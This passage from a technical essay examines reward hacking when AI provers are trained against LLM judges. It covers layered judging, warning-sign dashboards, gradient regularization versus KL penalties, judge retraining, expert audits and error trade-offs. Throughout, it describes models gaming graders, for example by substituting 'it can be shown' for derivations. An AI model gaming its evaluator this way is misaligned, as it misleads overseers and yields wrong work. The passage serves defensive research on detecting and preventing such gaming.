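The earlier proof containing the claim "it can be shown that no term exceeds 2c + 2" is short enough to pass the first layer, and the second removes any neat headings. A judge with the grading scheme might still give the proof 0.7, but one without the scheme might detect the gap and give it 0.2, which would then be the reward. The scheme keeps scores consistent, and the judges without it make it harder for the prover to score well by merely mentioning the items in the scheme.

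The rewriting step could also introduce errors. If the rewriting model replaced "it can be shown" with a derivation, the prover would get credit for a step it never wrote. The same can happen when a model translates a flawed proof into Lean.

The value of the third layer depends on how much the judges' errors differ. Gupta and Joshi, in their survey of reward errors, cite a finding that the votes of nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. Two models may therefore provide little more protection than one, although judging both with and without a scheme could add variety that a second model doesn't.

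MiniMax says that limiting the ways the prover can exploit the judge was among its most effective measures against reward hacking. Its description of the four layers doesn't include separate results for each, so it is unclear which of them mattered. M3's contest results don't show this either, because they also depend on a new base model, a repair model and a large search.

### Warning signs during training

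After M2, MiniMax built a dashboard to catch exploitation earlier. It tracks the gap between training and evaluation scores, clusters of very high and very low scores, the length of proofs and of the model's working, and the difference between scores on proof problems and on other problems. It also tracks repeated templates and openings, phrases that replace a derivation, and how often the model interrupts its working with "Wait." The dashboard combines these signals into one additional figure. MiniMax also recommends watching for disagreement between judges.

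Most of these signals have innocent explanations. Longer proofs, for example, may be more complete. Judges may disagree more because the prover has learned to fool one of them, or because it has started to use methods that one of them evaluates poorly. They may also disagree less because the prover has found an error that they all miss. As in the two-proof argument, the same graph can come from a prover that is improving or from one that is getting worse.

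A gap between the training judge and a separate scorer is better evidence because it compares two assessments of the same proofs, but it can't show which one is right. The other signals are most useful for choosing which proofs an expert should read. They can also give warning before a judge's scores look suspicious, since MiniMax found that exploitation usually developed through a slow change in style.

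Automated auditors may help with this reading. Gupta and Joshi report that one such system, which had no information about the judge, flagged all six runs in which Wang and colleagues' models had exploited an added bias. Those biases rewarded features such as self-praise, which are much easier to spot than a missing step in a proof.

### Limiting how the model changes

GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. If the KL divergence between the two models is K, the share of responses that are incorrect proofs accepted by the judge can differ from the reference model's share by at most √(K/2). For K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. The penalty limits the size of this change but not its direction, and it also holds back useful learning.

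*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a February 2026 paper by Ackermann and colleagues, takes a different approach. It starts from the idea that exploited rewards are often fragile. A judge may give high marks to a wrong answer with a particular jumble of brackets and much lower marks to a slight variation. The method therefore penalizes solutions for which a small change in the model's parameters would change the reward sharply. If J is the average reward, training maximizes

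J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where ∇J is the slope of the reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The program estimates the extra term by calculating the slope twice, at the current parameters and at slightly shifted ones. This adds little to the total cost because generating the answers takes much longer than updating the model.

Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on grade-school problems. One set of runs used the small judge described earlier, which could see the right answer, and the other used an exact answer checker. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

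| Training | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, exact checker | 1.5B model, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger model exploited the judge and, as a result, lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularization prevented this and outperformed the KL penalty in every column. Models trained with the exact checker were still 8 to 15 points more accurate than those trained with the judge and gradient regularization.

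Gradient regularization may work less well for proofs. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favor a wrong answer if the judge's mistake is stable under small changes. An unjustified leap in a proof may be such a mistake, because a judge that accepts "it can be shown" will probably accept "one readily verifies" too. Moya and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the judge accepts everything, so the slope of the reward is zero and the penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong. In their simulations, gradient regularization let accepted errors increase in settings where audits reduced them.

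### Retraining the judge and checking by hand

Retraining the judge on the prover's latest mistakes can close a known loophole. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, developers fine-tuned a judge on meaningless short responses that it had wrongly accepted. This cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two sets of problems. But a new search found other short responses that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

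A meaningless response is easy to label, but a new kind of flawed proof may require an expert. If the old judge supplies the labels, the new judge will probably miss the same flaws, even with meta-verification. Expert labels add information, but they need to cover enough correct proofs to keep the new judge from becoming too strict.

Checking a small random sample of accepted proofs can reveal a common problem. If 8% of accepted proofs are wrong, an expert who checks 30 of them has a 92% chance of seeing at least one wrong proof. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 26%. The expert's own mistakes also matter more when wrong proofs are rare. Suppose that 2% of accepted proofs are wrong and the expert misjudges 5% of proofs, as the Open Proof Corpus estimates. Out of 100 proofs, the expert will flag about seven as wrong, but about five of those will be correct. Having a second expert read the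 flagged proofs would remove most of these false alarms.

Random checks measure how often the judge is wrong, but checking suspicious proofs finds more errors for the same effort. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models trained on their own majority answers, in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately. The proofs that MiniMax's dashboard flags would be good candidates for checking. A developer would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because a sample of suspicious proofs would exaggerate it.

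How developers use the results also matters. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with an exact one on some training steps. According to Gupta and Joshi, using the exact checker on every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Moya and colleagues succeeded by auditing about a quarter of responses, possibly because they used each error they found to train directly against similar ones. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

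### Which kind of error does more harm

MiniMax's priority on false positives rests mainly on its experience with M2. The theory of random errors gives a more balanced answer. Let F be the judge's false-positive rate and N its false-negative rate. A correct proof earns 1 − N on average and a wrong one earns F, so the difference that training can learn from is

J = 1 − F − N.

This measure (a different J from the average reward above) counts the two kinds of error as equally harmful. For example, a judge that rejects every proof has a J of 0.

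Two judges with the same J (1 − F − N, where F is the false positive rate and N is the false negative rate) can affect training differently under GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose one judge has F = 10% and N = 30%, and another has F = 30% and N = 10%, so that J is 0.6 for both. On a problem that the prover solves 5% of the time, the average advantage of a correct proof exceeds that of a wrong one by about 1.8 with the first judge and 1.3 with the second. On a problem that it solves 95% of the time, the gap is about 1.3 with the first judge and 1.8 with the second. False positives are therefore more harmful than false negatives on hard problems, and less harmful on easy ones.

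Experiments also show a modest difference between the effects of false positives and false negatives when errors are random. In a test on programming problems that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained with accurate rewards scored 20.8. With J lowered to 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

The case for MiniMax's view is much stronger when the prover can learn to cause the judge's errors. A false positive then teaches the prover to repeat the mistake, which can lead to a collapse like those described earlier. A random false negative mostly wastes an attempt. If one of eight proofs is correct and the judge rejects them all, the prover learns nothing from that problem, but it isn't rewarded for a bad proof.

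Several studies nevertheless found that false negatives harmed training. In one, 38.5% of the 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct, and the checker had usually rejected them because it could not handle their language, format or notation. Using a small model to recover such answers during training raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. In another experiment, false negatives depended on the format of the answer, and correcting for them raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Egashira and colleagues found that progress could stall when a checker rejected correct answers across a whole category of problems. More attempts don't help in that case, because the checker rejects the same kind of correct answer every time.

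These studies used short answers or programs. A proof judge is more likely to reject a correct proof for omitting a routine step or using an unusual method, and a prover might respond by writing only long, conventional proofs. Wrong rejections may also be most frequent on problems where correct proofs are rare. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

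A stricter judge is therefore worth using if it removes more false positives than it adds false negatives, and on hard problems it can be worth using even if it adds somewhat more than it removes. Pessimistic aggregation removed more than it added in both comparisons above, raising J from about 0.58 to 0.67 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.58 to 0.64 for Kong and colleagues' judge. MiniMax doesn't report the corresponding error rates for M3's judges, so outsiders can't tell whether the four layers rejected too many correct proofs.
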